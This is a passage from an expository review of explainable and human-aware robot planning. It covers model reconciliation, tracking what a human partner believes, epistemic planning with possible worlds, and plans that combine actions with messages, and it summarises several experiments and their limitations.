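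The accuracy of the reason depends on the samples and the classifiers. A concept that happened to be present every time the action succeeded would stay on the list even if it had nothing to do with the success. The system therefore calculates its confidence in each explanation and withholds those below a threshold.

### How people explain and judge plans

In 2018 experiments with search-and-rescue maps, Chakraborti and colleagues tested whether people explain plans by correcting someone's model. Each of 22 students marked corrections on a teammate's faulty map to explain 12 robot routes. All had to convince the teammate that the route was valid and optimal, and ten were also told to use as little information as possible.

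The ten students who had to be brief mostly produced minimally complete explanations, while the 12 who didn't mostly marked every difference between the maps. So people can find short explanations when they need to, but they don't necessarily prefer them. The maps had few differences and there was no time pressure, so marking everything was easy.

Most students agreed that the corrections were necessary, but they were less sure that the corrections were sufficient. Those who had to be brief were less confident overall. Many who had no limit added written notes. Some students compared the route's cost with that of alternatives, or argued against particular routes the teammate might expect. The basic method leaves the listener to work out why the corrected map makes the route best.

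In the second experiment, the 27 people playing the commander had to decide whether each route was optimal or merely valid. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. They received all the differences, a minimally complete explanation, or only the differences that concerned the plan's actions. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly, including those who received the minimal version. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and most strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

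This suggests that a few corrections can be enough for the person receiving them, even though the students who wrote them had doubts. However, the right answer after a full or minimally complete explanation was always "optimal", so a participant who just trusted the robot would also have done well. Trust can't explain the whole result, because people also usually answered correctly on the maps where the third kind of explanation showed only that the route was valid. The study had no comparison group without explanations. It also covered only differences between maps, such as a blocked corridor, which may take less thought to understand than a rule about when a robot must tuck its arm.

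The number of corrections is also an incomplete measure of an explanation's quality. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory. In the Fetch example, the two shortest monotonic explanations are the same length, so the formula can't be used to choose between them.

### When the human doesn't reason like a planner

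The 2017 method assumes that the human can find the best plan in her model as well as the planner can. There is reason to doubt this, because the commanders asked for explanations of routes that were already the best on their own maps. If a person doesn't check whether a plan is optimal, an explanation that proves its optimality may contain facts she didn't need.

Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't perfectly rational but say the explanations have still proved useful in studies. They also note that a weaker test could replace optimality. A robot could aim only to make its plan nearly optimal in her model, or better than the few plans she is likely to think of. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans at all. It studies systems that combine discrete actions with continuous quantities such as temperature, for which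 no algorithm can find an optimal plan in every case. A weaker test therefore seems sensible for practical as well as psychological reasons.

Sharing every relevant fact may not be enough for a person to understand a plan. A commander with a perfect map of a large building might still not see why a winding route is the shortest. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) cites Sakai and Nagai's list of requirements, under which a person needs an adequate idea of the robot's model and constraints and of how it generates plans. Minimal explanations may make plans even harder to understand, because they leave out everything the person could in principle work out.

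Sreedharan and colleagues suggest several remedies. The person can ask about specific alternatives. The robot can simplify the problem, for instance by leaving out details or explaining one subgoal at a time. It can also show her a plan that uses her preferred action and point out that this plan is worse than the robot's, although one example doesn't prove that every such plan is worse. These remedies come mostly from techniques that make planning easier for computers. Sreedharan and colleagues say researchers are still far from an accurate model of how much reasoning a person can do, so a robot can't reliably predict which simplification will help her. It could avoid some of the difficulty by choosing a plan that needs less explanation, or by telling her the steps in an order that is easier to follow.

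### Explanations generated with language models

A language model can infer what a person believes from an ordinary question. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use one for a robot arm on a wheelchair. Suppose the user asks why the arm can't grasp the "greenish cup". The language model first looks for a matching object in the robot's database and finds a green mug. It then checks whether the grasp is available, whether the robot currently detects the mug, and whether a precondition is blocking the action. If the robot hasn't detected the mug, that is the explanation. The robot doesn't need a full model of the user because it can infer the relevant belief from her question.

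The user can also correct the robot. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can answer that the drawer is closed, and the system changes the robot's record. The original formula doesn't allow for this, since it treats the robot's model as correct. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) instead assumes that neither side starts with a complete model. In its framework, a dialogue can begin when the person interrupts or does something the robot didn't expect.

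Besch and colleagues tested their system on 40 recorded situations, with three runs of each. One of the researchers and a language model compared every answer with a reference answer written in advance. The system was right every time about whether an object was missing from the robot's model of the scene. It was right 79% of the time about unmet preconditions and 78% of the time about how to recover. Many errors came from obscure names in the robot's database, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet. Adding a dictionary of these names raised the score for preconditions to 92%.

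A language model given only the camera image and a general description of the robot did considerably worse, so access to the robot's own models clearly helped. However, the score for preconditions is based on only 11 situations, and the same language model generated and judged the answers. The two judges agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), which makes serious bias less likely. The researchers haven't yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful, and the system explains why single actions fail but not why a whole plan is optimal.

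Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use language models more narrowly, to translate the user's questions and the answers of a conventional program that works out which goals conflict. If a parent asks how to find time to cook dinner, the program finds that dinner conflicts with the children's match, and the language model turns this into a reply that the parent would have to cancel the match.

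In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment, 131 people planned a family's afternoon with 19 possible goals and 224 conflicts between them. Each goal was worth points, and the best possible plan scored 27. People who could ask questions in their own words averaged 20.8 points, and those who chose from fixed questions averaged 20.5, which is not a significant difference. But the first group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. In a manual check of 100 questions, the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. In some of the other nine, it failed to consult the conflict-finding program when it should have. The researchers did not measure whether the model's summaries of the program's answers were correct, so a user could have received a fluent but wrong account of a correct result.

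Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, adapt the wording of explanations to the reader. Their system estimates a user's attention and understanding, which it can't observe directly, and uses the estimates to choose the tone, structure and level of detail for a language model to use. They generated 72 explanations for three kinds of reader, from planning experts to people with no technical background, and collected reactions from 32 participants. They regard the results as preliminary. This addresses limited human reasoning more directly than counting corrections does, but a reader can accept a well-worded explanation without understanding the plan.

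Fouilhé and colleagues separate the two jobs partly because earlier studies had found that language models couldn't plan reliably. That finding is out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed the strongest conventional planner on newly created tasks with standard descriptions. They checked each plan with a validation program.

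Such a program can confirm that a plan works, but not that the stated reason for it is true. A robot could check each fact in a generated explanation against its own model before saying it. It would still have to estimate the listener's model or ask her afterwards to check whether those facts are enough, because that depends on what she believes.

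## Letting the human see a fact or telling them

Most model reconciliation methods need an initial estimate of what the person believes. Rachid Alami's group in Toulouse has built planners that work out part of this estimate themselves. The planners track where the person is and what she can see, predict which facts she will miss, and plan for her to learn the ones she needs.

### Tracking what the human knows

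In the 2022 version of the pasta task by Favier and colleagues, only the robot can turn on the stove and add salt, and only the person can fetch the pasta and pour it into the pot. For every fact, the planner stores the true value, an estimate of the value the person believes, and the place the fact belongs to. It also stores whether the fact is observable, like whether the stove is on, or inferable, like whether the salt has been added. Whoever sets up the task labels each fact as observable or inferable by hand. In a second test task, where a robot and a person pack boxes, the sticker on a box is observable and the number of balls inside is inferable.

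The planner updates the person's beliefs in four ways:

- **Acting:** she learns all the effects of her own actions.
- **Watching:** if she is in the same place as the robot when it acts, she learns all the effects of its action, including the inferable ones.
- **Looking around:** at every step, she learns the true value of each observable fact in the place where she is.
- **Being told:** a message from the robot corrects one fact.

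Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023), in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, write the first three as a calculation in two steps. Suppose an action changes fact $x$ to the value $w$, and $b(x)$ is what she believed about $x$ before. The first step covers acting and watching:

$$b'(x) = \begin{cases} w & \text{if she performs or watches the action} \\ b(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

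The second step covers looking around. If $v(x)$ is the true value after the action, then

$$b_{\text{new}}(x) = \begin{cases} v(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is observable and she is in the same place} \\ b'(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the person leaves for the pasta before the robot has done anything, her beliefs develop like this:

| Step | True state | What she believes |
|---|---|---|
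| She goes to the next room | Stove off, no salt | Stove off, no salt |
| The robot turns on the stove | Stove on, no salt | Stove off, no salt |
| She picks up the pasta | Stove on, no salt | Stove off, no salt |
| The robot adds salt | Stove on, salt in | Stove off, no salt |
| She returns and looks around | Stove on, salt in | Stove on, no salt |
| The robot tells her about the salt | Stove on, salt in | Stove on, salt in |

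She then pours in the pasta. The robot never mentions the stove because the planner has worked out that she will see it.

Looking around can also correct beliefs that were false from the start. In another test case, the pasta is already in the kitchen, but the person thinks it is still in the next room. The group's older planner sends her to fetch pasta that isn't there. The 2022 planner predicts that she will notice it in the kitchen, so the robot says nothing. If she instead wrongly thinks the pasta is in the kitchen, the 2022 planner doesn't predict that she will notice it is missing, because the planner has no separate fact for "the pasta is not here". The robot then tells her something she could see for herself.

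### Deciding whether a false belief matters

The planner corrects only relevant belief divergences. To test for relevance, it compares what the person could do next given her beliefs $b$ with what she could do given the true state $v$. If $A(b)$ and $A(v)$ are the two sets of possible actions, the divergence is relevant when

$$A(b) \neq A(v)$$

or when one of the actions would have different effects in the two cases. When she comes back with the pasta, she could pour it in if she knew the truth, but she believes there is no salt, so she can only wait. The divergence is therefore relevant. By this test, missing the cleaning of the counter doesn't matter.

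Once the planner has found a relevant divergence, it looks for the smallest set of facts to tell her:

1. It lists every fact on which her beliefs differ from the truth.
2. It creates one message for each of these facts and gives all the messages the same cost.
3. It tries each message alone, then pairs, then larger sets, and stops at the first set that leaves no relevant divergence.

This is a breadth-first search. Suppose the robot has salted the water and cleaned the counter while she was away. If it told her only about the counter, she would still be waiting for salt. Telling her about the salt is enough, so the search stops at that one message. The search for a minimally complete explanation is similar, but it continues until the robot's whole plan looks optimal to her, whereas this one stops once she can take the right next step.

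Favier and colleagues call their relevance test myopic because it checks only one step ahead, not whether the false belief would help or harm the task in the end. Suppose the person can take a spoon from either of two drawers and doesn't know that the robot has emptied one. The planner would have the robot tell her because she has lost an option, even if she always uses the other drawer. It would treat this false belief as seriously as one that could ruin the meal.

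### The simulation results

Favier and colleagues compared the 2022 planner with its predecessor, the first version of HATP/EHDA. For each of the two tasks, they generated 512 starting states, and in 448 of them the person and the robot began with different beliefs.

| | Cooking pasta | Packing boxes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old planner succeeded | 18.6% | 25.0% | 21.8% |
| New planner succeeded | 100% | 100% | 100% |
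| New plans that used speech | 54.9% | 68.8% | 61.9% |

About 80% of the old planner's failures involved an action that was impossible in practice, such as picking up pasta from the wrong room. The rest were deadlocks, in which the person might wait forever for the robot to add salt it had already added.

The tests counted a plan as successful if it worked for a simulated person whose beliefs changed exactly as the planner predicted, so the 100% success rate shows mainly that the planner is consistent with its own assumptions. The comparison also favors the new planner, since the old one wasn't designed for false beliefs and solved every problem that began without them. The share of plans with speech is more informative. Almost 40% of the plans needed no message, even though seven out of eight starting states contained a false belief.

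### Delaying an action until the human can see it

The 2023 planner can also prevent a false belief from forming. In its version of the pasta task, either partner can add the salt. If the robot salts the water while the human is away, she might not realize it and salt the water again, which is worse than a delay. The robot can avoid this without speaking by waiting until she returns to add the salt. Favier and colleagues suggest that delaying may be useful in noisy places, where speech takes more effort to understand.

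The planner first makes a plan that uses speech and checks which fact the robot has to mention. It considers a delay only if there is one such fact, the fact is inferable, and the person's belief about it was correct at the start. It then searches back through the plan for the action the person didn't see that made this belief false. Just before that action, it starts an alternative branch in which the robot waits until the person returns and then acts in front of them.

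The person is free to choose what she does, so the complete plan has a branch for each of her possible choices. If she begins by adding the salt herself, she sees the robot turn on the stove before she leaves. She then misses only the cleaning of the counter, which isn't relevant. If she leaves first, the robot can follow either of two branches:

- It turns on the stove and adds the salt while she is away, then tells her about the salt when she returns.
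- It turns on the stove, waits, and adds the salt once she is back.

In the second branch, the planner makes the robot stand idle while she is away, although it could have been cleaning the counter.

Favier and colleagues tested the 2023 planner on 512 problems in each of three tasks. In the new task, car maintenance, a robot refills the washer fluid and engine oil at the front of a car while a person may be replacing a bulb at the rear. The team allowed a delay only when it didn't make the person wait.

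| Share of plans with speech | Speech only | With delays allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking pasta | 69.5% | 65.2% |
| Packing boxes | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| Car maintenance | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| Average | 72.6% | 68.1% |

Delaying reduced the need for speech only slightly. This is probably because seven of the eight test problems started with the person holding a false belief, which a delay can't correct. Delays might help much more in a kitchen where people start with the same information and keep leaving the room. The planner also treats every message as instantaneous, so it doesn't compare how long the robot waits with how long speaking would take.

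The Toulouse group did test a related planner with 25 people, who stacked colored cubes with a simulated robot, but the experiment examined who should take the initiative, not belief tracking. According to a 2025 talk by Favier and colleagues, the robot was sometimes wrong about whether its partner wanted to finish the task early or be free early. When it also took the initiative, participants rated the collaboration as significantly less adaptive and efficient. A robot that let the person decide first handled the same mistake much better. This is a good reason to plan for all of a person's choices, but it doesn't show that people's beliefs change as the kitchen planner predicts.

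### Coordinating without agreeing on a plan

The 2022 and 2023 planners can't represent a person's doubt. In their models, a person who has been away either knows that the water is salted or believes that it isn't. In reality, she would probably wonder whether the robot had added salt and perhaps ask.

Dynamic epistemic logic represents doubt with possible worlds. A state contains all the worlds that someone might consider possible and records which ones each agent can't tell apart. An agent knows a fact if it is true in every world that she can't distinguish from the real one. If she doesn't know whether the water is salted, she can't distinguish a world with salt from one without. Announcing that it is salted removes the world without salt.

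Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*, use this logic to plan for agents who share a goal but haven't agreed on a plan. In their example, Anne is going on vacation and Bob wants to borrow her apartment. She could leave the key under the doormat, and Bob could pick it up and let himself in. Every step is physically possible, but the plan fails because Bob doesn't know where the key is. If Anne also calls to tell him, the plan works. She doesn't have to tell him to pick it up and open the door, because he can work that out himself.

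A plan is implicitly coordinated if each agent, when it is their turn, knows that their action is possible and that the rest of the plan will then succeed. For actions $a_1$ to $a_n$ by agents $1$ to $n$ and a goal $\gamma$, this means that the following must be true at the start:

$$K_1((a_1))\, K_2((a_2)) \cdots K_n((a_n))\, \gamma$$

$K_i$ means "agent $i$ knows that", and $((a))$ means "action $a$ is possible and leads to a state where". For Anne and Bob, the formula means that Anne knows she can call, and that afterwards Bob will know that he can take the key and that he will then have it. To check this, the planner shifts to the next agent's perspective before every action and considers only what that agent knows.

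Implicit coordination in this sense can involve explicit communication. Anne's phone call is an explicit message, but the coordination is implicit because nobody tells Bob what to do.

### When an announcement is cheaper than an action

In this framework, announcements and physical actions are both ordinary steps in a plan, so the planner can compare them by cost. Bolander (2021), in *Theory of Mind and Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, gives the example of a person who wants a cube but doesn't know which of two boxes it is in. The robot knows that it is in box 1. It can pick up the cube and hand it to her, which takes two physical actions, or it can tell her where the cube is and let her pick it up. If each physical action costs 1 and an announcement costs $c$, the two plans cost

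$$1 + 1 = 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad c + 1$$

The announcement is therefore better whenever $c < 1$. This rule is reliable only if the value of $c$ is accurate. Someone in the middle of a phone call, for example, might much prefer to be handed the cube. The formula also gives equal weight to the robot's effort and the person's, which many designers of assistive robots wouldn't want.

The planner in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann, 2021) counts every action, including an announcement, as one step and minimizes the number of steps in the worst case. The two plans for the cube would be equally good by that measure.

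The researchers ran the planner on Pepper, a humanoid robot. In one task, Pepper and a person each looked for a particular cube in four closed boxes, and each could reach only two. The planner had Pepper look into its two boxes and speak only if it found the person's cube, since the other cubes had nothing to do with the goal. The researchers contrast this with a robot that plans to find someone's glasses and tell her where they are. If she finds them first, a robot that can't take her perspective might still tell her that they are in her hands.

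A robot can also decide whom to tell. In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) had already used this logic on a robot for false-belief tasks, which test whether someone understands that another person holds an outdated belief. Bolander describes a later version that makes helpful announcements. In one example, two cubes are already in the same box when a person who has been in the room all along asks for two cubes in the same box, and the robot stays silent. When a colleague returns to the room and makes the same request, the robot replies, "It is already true."

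Keeping track of possible worlds can take a lot of computation. Engesser and colleagues' planner needed about five seconds to plan how to pass a letter through a network of 50 agents, but about two hours for a puzzle in which two card players tell each other their hands in public without revealing any card to a third player. Part of the problem is that the number of worlds can grow quickly, doubling with every flip when two agents take turns flipping a coin in secret. Bolander and colleagues' 2021 planner avoids this by merging worlds that are equivalent for everyone, so it never needs more than two worlds for the coin problem.

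### Opaque boxes and unanswered questions

*An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) added possible worlds to the Toulouse planner. A designer using dynamic epistemic logic normally has to specify how each action changes everyone's beliefs, but the Toulouse planner still infers most of these changes from where the agents are and what they can see. It also assumes that the person knows roughly what the robot might do while she is away.

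In the test task, a person and a robot sort cubes into two boxes on a main table. Cubes that start on the same table must go together into a box of their own, but it doesn't matter which box. In the simplest version, a red cube starts on the main table and a white one on another table, and the person goes to fetch the white one.

At first, she thinks the robot may have picked up the red cube or done nothing, which makes two possible worlds. By the time she has the white cube, there are four, because the red cube could be on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2. In fact, the robot has put it in box 1. When she returns, she sees that it is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, so two worlds remain.

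If the boxes are transparent, she can see the red cube and puts the white one in the other box. If they are opaque, she doesn't know which box is empty. The planner assumes that she will act only if her action is possible in every world she still considers possible, so she can't continue yet. The robot has up to three options:

- **Inform her:** it tells her that box 2 is empty.
- **Wait to be asked:** she knows what information she is missing, so she can ask for it.
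- **Delay an action:** this works if a yellow cube also started on the main table. The robot keeps hold of it until she is back and then puts it in box 1 in front of her. Because the red and yellow cubes have to share a box, she can infer that the red one is in box 1 too.

The 2023 planner would have assumed she still believed both boxes were empty, so the robot would have spoken as soon as she returned. If the planner models her uncertainty, the robot has a reason to wait for a question. This could be less annoying, but it relies on her to ask.

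Shekhar and colleagues tested the planner on six versions of the cube task and three versions of a cooking task. The results for the cubes were:

| Cubes | Boxes | Most actions the robot could take while apart | Speech in the plan | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Transparent | 2 | No | 9 seconds |
| 2 | Opaque | 2 | Yes | 14 seconds |
| 3 | Transparent | 2 | No | 10 minutes |
| 3 | Opaque | 2 | Yes | 16 minutes |
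| 3 | Transparent | 4 | No | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | Opaque | 4 | Yes | 3.5 hours |

Transparent boxes removed the need for speech in every case. But the planner needs hours even with only three cubes and two boxes, mainly because the person has to consider every sequence of actions the robot might have taken. If the robot has $m$ choices at each step and can take up to $K$ steps while she is away, the number of possibilities grows roughly as $m^K$. Shekhar and colleagues recommend the method for short face-to-face interactions. They describe their tests, which involved no people, as preliminary.

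### Showing a hidden fact through another action

The yellow cube is useful because its position reveals where the red one is. More generally, a robot could change something visible to reveal something hidden. For example, it could leave the open salt container beside the pot whenever it has salted the water. The person would need to know that the robot does this consistently to infer from the container that the water is salted.

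Shekhar and colleagues mention this kind of signaling, which one of them had studied earlier in planning for teams of artificial agents, but leave it for future work with people. A University of Toulouse summary of the group's 2023 and 2024 research describes robots that inform, wait for questions or delay actions, but doesn't mention signaling through a correlated action. It also describes a connection to an external reasoning program that updates the person's beliefs from robot actions she can observe. Such a program could perhaps supply the link between the container and the salt.

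A similar gap appears in research on hidden goals. In *Better Eager Than Lazy*, Bolander, Engesser and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when agents with a shared goal each make their own implicitly coordinated plan. In one example, two agents have to move a chess piece from the middle of a row of five squares to either end, but one can move it only left and the other only right. If both are lazy, each waits for the other and the piece never moves, while two eager agents may keep moving it back and forth forever.

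Agents that always choose the shortest plan, and prefer to act themselves when plans are equally short, avoid both problems as long as they have the same information. They can still fail if one knows only that the left end is a target and the other knows only that the right end is, because each keeps undoing the other's moves. No rule about eagerness or laziness can fix this, because each agent has only one sensible move given what it knows.

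People would probably solve the problem quickly, because a move to the left suggests a target on the left. An inverse-planning observer makes this kind of inference. Bolander and colleagues propose adding this ability in future work, but for now their agents need announcements. In a second example, two robots have to pass each other without knowing each other's destination. A robot can announce that it has arrived by visibly powering down, but the two still need seven moves, compared with five if they know each other's destinations. If they could interpret each other's actions, a robot could signal its arrival by deliberately staying where it was.

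### Staying in the human's field of view

The Toulouse planners assume that someone in the kitchen sees everything that happens there, but a person chopping onions with her back to the stove can't see what happens on it. Hsu, Defranco and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning*, limit the simulated person's view to 120 degrees. An object also has to stay in view for three time steps before she registers it. When it leaves her view, she remembers it as she last saw it.

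The test was a cooking game where a person and a robot prepare steaks, chop onions and wash plates. The simulated person chooses whichever subtask looks immediately useful given what she has seen. If she hasn't noticed that the robot is bringing an onion, she may get one herself.

The robot can't be sure which subtask she has chosen, so the planner treats the problem as a POMDP. It samples short sequences of robot movements, looks for ones that would bring new information into her view, and estimates how the rest of the task would go if that information changed her mind. The planner penalizes every step, so a detour is worthwhile only if it saves more work later. It simplifies the longer-term estimate by ignoring the limits on her view once she has chosen her next subtask, so that it can plan while the game is running.

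In one kitchen, the robot walked beside the person for three time steps so that she would notice the onion it was carrying. In another kitchen, it waited for her to pass before it picked up a plate that she might otherwise have looked for. It sometimes moved in a staircase pattern to stay in view. Unlike the robot that delays the salt, this one can often keep working while making itself visible.

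In simulations of six kitchens, teams with the new planner needed 152.1 actions on average, compared with 165.1 for teams with a planner that assumed the person could see everything. This improvement of about 8% again depends on the simulated person behaving as the planner predicts.

Hsu and colleagues then had 27 people play with both robots in two kitchens. The screen showed only what the person's character could see. Participants chose subtasks, and the program moved the character along the shortest path. They could interrupt a subtask if they discovered, for example, that the grill was already full.

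In a kitchen shaped like an upside-down U, people who worked with the new planner interrupted themselves significantly less often, and what they had seen of the kitchen was significantly closer to its true state. Neither difference was significant in a kitchen with a central island. Hsu and colleagues think this is because people there could see the whole room whenever they delivered a dish. If they are right, a robot gains little by staying in view when its partner will soon look around anyway.

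This study provides better evidence than the purely simulated ones because real people chose what to do next. However, it calculated the knowledge gap from what had appeared on the screen, not from what people noticed or remembered. In a separate virtual-reality kitchen, the robot similarly took longer routes and waited in view, but its only partners were experts who followed set rules for choosing subtasks.

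Participants sometimes found the robot's behavior inefficient or confusing. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the approximations that make real-time planning possible. A well-chosen detour could also cause this reaction, because someone who sees a robot walking beside her with an onion may not realize that it took that route so that she would see it. This robot cannot explain itself because its planner chooses only among movements and ordinary kitchen actions.

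## Choosing actions and messages in one plan

If a robot's planner can choose only physical actions, the robot may walk beside its partner so that she notices an onion, but it can't tell her about the onion. In model reconciliation, the robot usually chooses a route first and then looks for an explanation. Both approaches can miss good combinations of actions and messages. For example, a slightly longer route may need much less explanation, or one short message may make a long detour unnecessary. To find these combinations, a planner has to compare actions and messages while it is choosing the plan.

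### Balanced plans

In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues combined explicable planning and explanation in a planner they named MEGA (Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm). It looks for a plan $\pi$ and a set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$ that minimize

$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha \left[\, C(\pi, \mathcal{M}^R) - C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R} \right]$$

The first term is the number of corrections the robot sends. The bracket is how much more the plan costs the robot than its best plan would. The designer chooses $\alpha$, the number of corrections the robot would send to avoid one extra unit of cost. The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must be optimal in the human's corrected model. Chakraborti and colleagues call the compromises between the two extremes balanced plans.

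If $\alpha$ is zero, detours carry no penalty, and the robot chooses whichever plan needs the fewest corrections. It may still have to send one, as in the rescue demonstration, where a passage on the commander's expected route was completely closed. If $\alpha$ is high, the robot keeps its best plan and explains it. When every detour is at least one unit worse than the best plan, setting $\alpha$ to the number of differences between the two models is enough, since even the smallest detour is then penalized as much as explaining every difference.

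In one test problem, a robot bartender can pour a shot while it holds the shaker, but onlookers think it needs a free hand. At low values of $\alpha$, the robot works more as they expect and puts things down between steps. At higher values, it uses both hands and explains more.

The search tries sets of corrections in the same order as the one for minimally complete explanations, but it doesn't start with a fixed plan:

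1. For each corrected model, it finds the best plan in that model and calculates the sum above.
2. It stops at the first model whose best plan is also the best plan for the robot. Larger sets would only add corrections, because the detour already costs nothing.
3. It returns the plan and corrections with the lowest sum so far.

A designer can change $\alpha$ without repeating the search, because only the last step depends on $\alpha$. Choosing the plan and the explanation together can also help a robot that always uses its best plan, because if two plans tie for best, one may need fewer corrections than the other.

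The search is slow. In one bartender problem, it took 19 seconds when the models differed in two places and 93 minutes when they differed in ten. It can also miss the best combination, because MEGA checks only one of the plans that tie for best in the human's corrected model, and some of these may be worse for the robot than others. Chakraborti and colleagues state that MEGA always finds the smallest explanation, but in a later book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe it as an approximate method whose explanations may be longer than necessary.

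### What commanders made of balanced plans

The experiment in which 27 people judged a rescue robot's routes also tested balanced plans. Each participant saw 12 maps. On six, the robot took its best route, and on the other six, it could take a balanced or explicable route instead. The table gives the averages for each kind of route.

| | Robot's best route | Balanced route | Explicable route |
|---|---|---|---|
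| Corrections needed | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost to the robot | 5.5 | 8.5 | 16 |
| Cases | 124 | 25 | 40 |

The balanced routes saved 1.5 corrections and added 3 units of cost. These averages come from different mixes of maps, and 25 cases is a small number. If they all came from one map, the robot would choose the explicable route for $\alpha$ below about 0.13, the balanced route up to 0.5, and its own best route above that.

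Participants asked for explanations about as often for balanced routes as for the robot's best routes, because both looked suboptimal on their maps. Only the fully explicable routes reduced the requests. A balanced plan therefore shortens the explanation but apparently doesn't make the person less likely to need one. For a busy commander, the interruption may matter more than whether she hears one correction or three.

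The participants also seemed to fall into two groups, those who asked for explanations very often and those who didn't. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn a suitable $\alpha$ for each person from this behavior. This seems reasonable, although the scoring also influenced how often people asked.

The published version, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (2019), adds that $\alpha$ could change with the situation, for example when a robot's connection improves. It also notes that the number of corrections is only a stand-in for both the robot's effort in sending an explanation and the human's effort in understanding it.

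### Turning explanations into actions

In MEGA, the human learns only from messages. If the robot drives through a corridor that she thought was blocked, her model stays the same until the robot tells her the corridor is clear. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) removed this limitation by including the human's beliefs in the planning problem.

Their method pairs every fact $p$ with a second fact, $\mathcal{B}(p)$, which is true when the human believes $p$. In the kitchen, "salt in pot" would be paired with "she believes there is salt in the pot". The planner also needs to track what she believes about the robot's abilities, so it adds a switch for every part of her model that an explanation could correct. An explanation is then an ordinary action that flips a switch or, for a fact about the starting situation, corrects her belief. Like any other action,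 it has a cost.

The planner merges the robot's version of each task action with the human's version. The preconditions of the merged action are

$$\begin{aligned} \mathrm{pre}(a) = {} & \mathrm{pre}_R(a) \,\cup\, \{\mathcal{B}(\phi) : \phi \text{ in both versions}\} \\ & \cup\, \{\mu^+(\phi) \rightarrow \mathcal{B}(\phi) : \phi \text{ only in the robot's}\} \\ & \cup\, \{\mu^-(\phi) \rightarrow \mathcal{B}(\phi) : \phi \text{ only in the human's}\} \end{aligned}$$

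The set $\mathrm{pre}_R(a)$ contains everything the robot actually needs. The rest ensures that the action looks possible to the human. The switch $\mu^+(\phi)$ turns on when the robot tells her about a condition she didn't know, and $\mu^-(\phi)$ turns off when the robot tells her that a condition she thought applied does not.

Suppose the person watching the Fetch robot doesn't know that it can move only with its arm tucked. The robot has to tuck its arm before it moves, whatever she believes. Once it has told her the rule, she must also believe that the arm is tucked, or the move will look impossible to her. A single action can also change both the world and her beliefs.

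The result is a single planning problem that existing planners can solve. Adding the human's beliefs makes the problem larger, but only in proportion to the original's size. Finding a valid plan remains PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary planning. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

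This efficiency comes from several simplifications. The planner assumes that the human is never unsure whether a fact is true, that the robot knows everything she believes, and that she sees everything meant to inform her. It also ignores what she thinks the robot believes about her. *Expectation-Aware Planning* therefore can't represent a person who wonders whether the robot has added the salt, as a planner with possible worlds can.

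Sreedharan and colleagues call the results self-explaining plans, since some of the actions explain the others. The planner can place an explanation anywhere in the plan, but they suggest requiring each explanation to come before the robot first uses the action it concerns. This avoids confusing the person and leaves the planner fewer possible orderings to search. Explanations can also have preconditions. For example, a rescue robot might have to reach a spot with radio reception before it can send one.

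### Actions that explain themselves

Because task actions can change the human's beliefs, the robot doesn't need to explain effects she can see. People rely on this too when they demonstrate a skill instead of first describing it. The planner can also account for what she would infer. If a door opens only when it is unlocked, the planner can have a rule that anyone who sees it open will believe it was unlocked. Sreedharan and colleagues call this an epistemic side effect.

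A designer has to write these rules or generate them with a rough heuristic, such as assuming that people who see a conditional effect will infer its condition. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest applying this heuristic only to facts that haven't played a part earlier in the plan, so that the robot doesn't expect the person to reason backward through everything it has done.

She also has to be watching to learn from an action's side effects. If the robot submits a list of steps for approval before it starts, she can't see the door open, so the robot may have to tell her that the door is unlocked.

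The merged preconditions guarantee that every step of a plan looks possible to the human partner, but she may still know of a plan that seems better. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore have the planner check, whenever it reaches the goal, whether the plan's task actions are optimal in her corrected model. If they aren't, it rejects the plan and continues searching.

### The choice between two rescue routes

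Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on a robot that has to travel from point P1 to point P17 in a damaged building. The commander's beliefs differ from the robot's in three ways:

| | What the commander believes | What the robot knows |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor from P16 to P17 | Clear | Blocked |
| Passage from P2 to P3 | Blocked by fire | Clear |
| Door at P8 | Locked | Unlocked |

She expects the robot to go through P7, P15 and P16 and reach P17 by the corridor that is actually blocked. Most of the robot's actions, including opening a door, cost 10, but going through a door costs 20 and clearing rubble costs 50.

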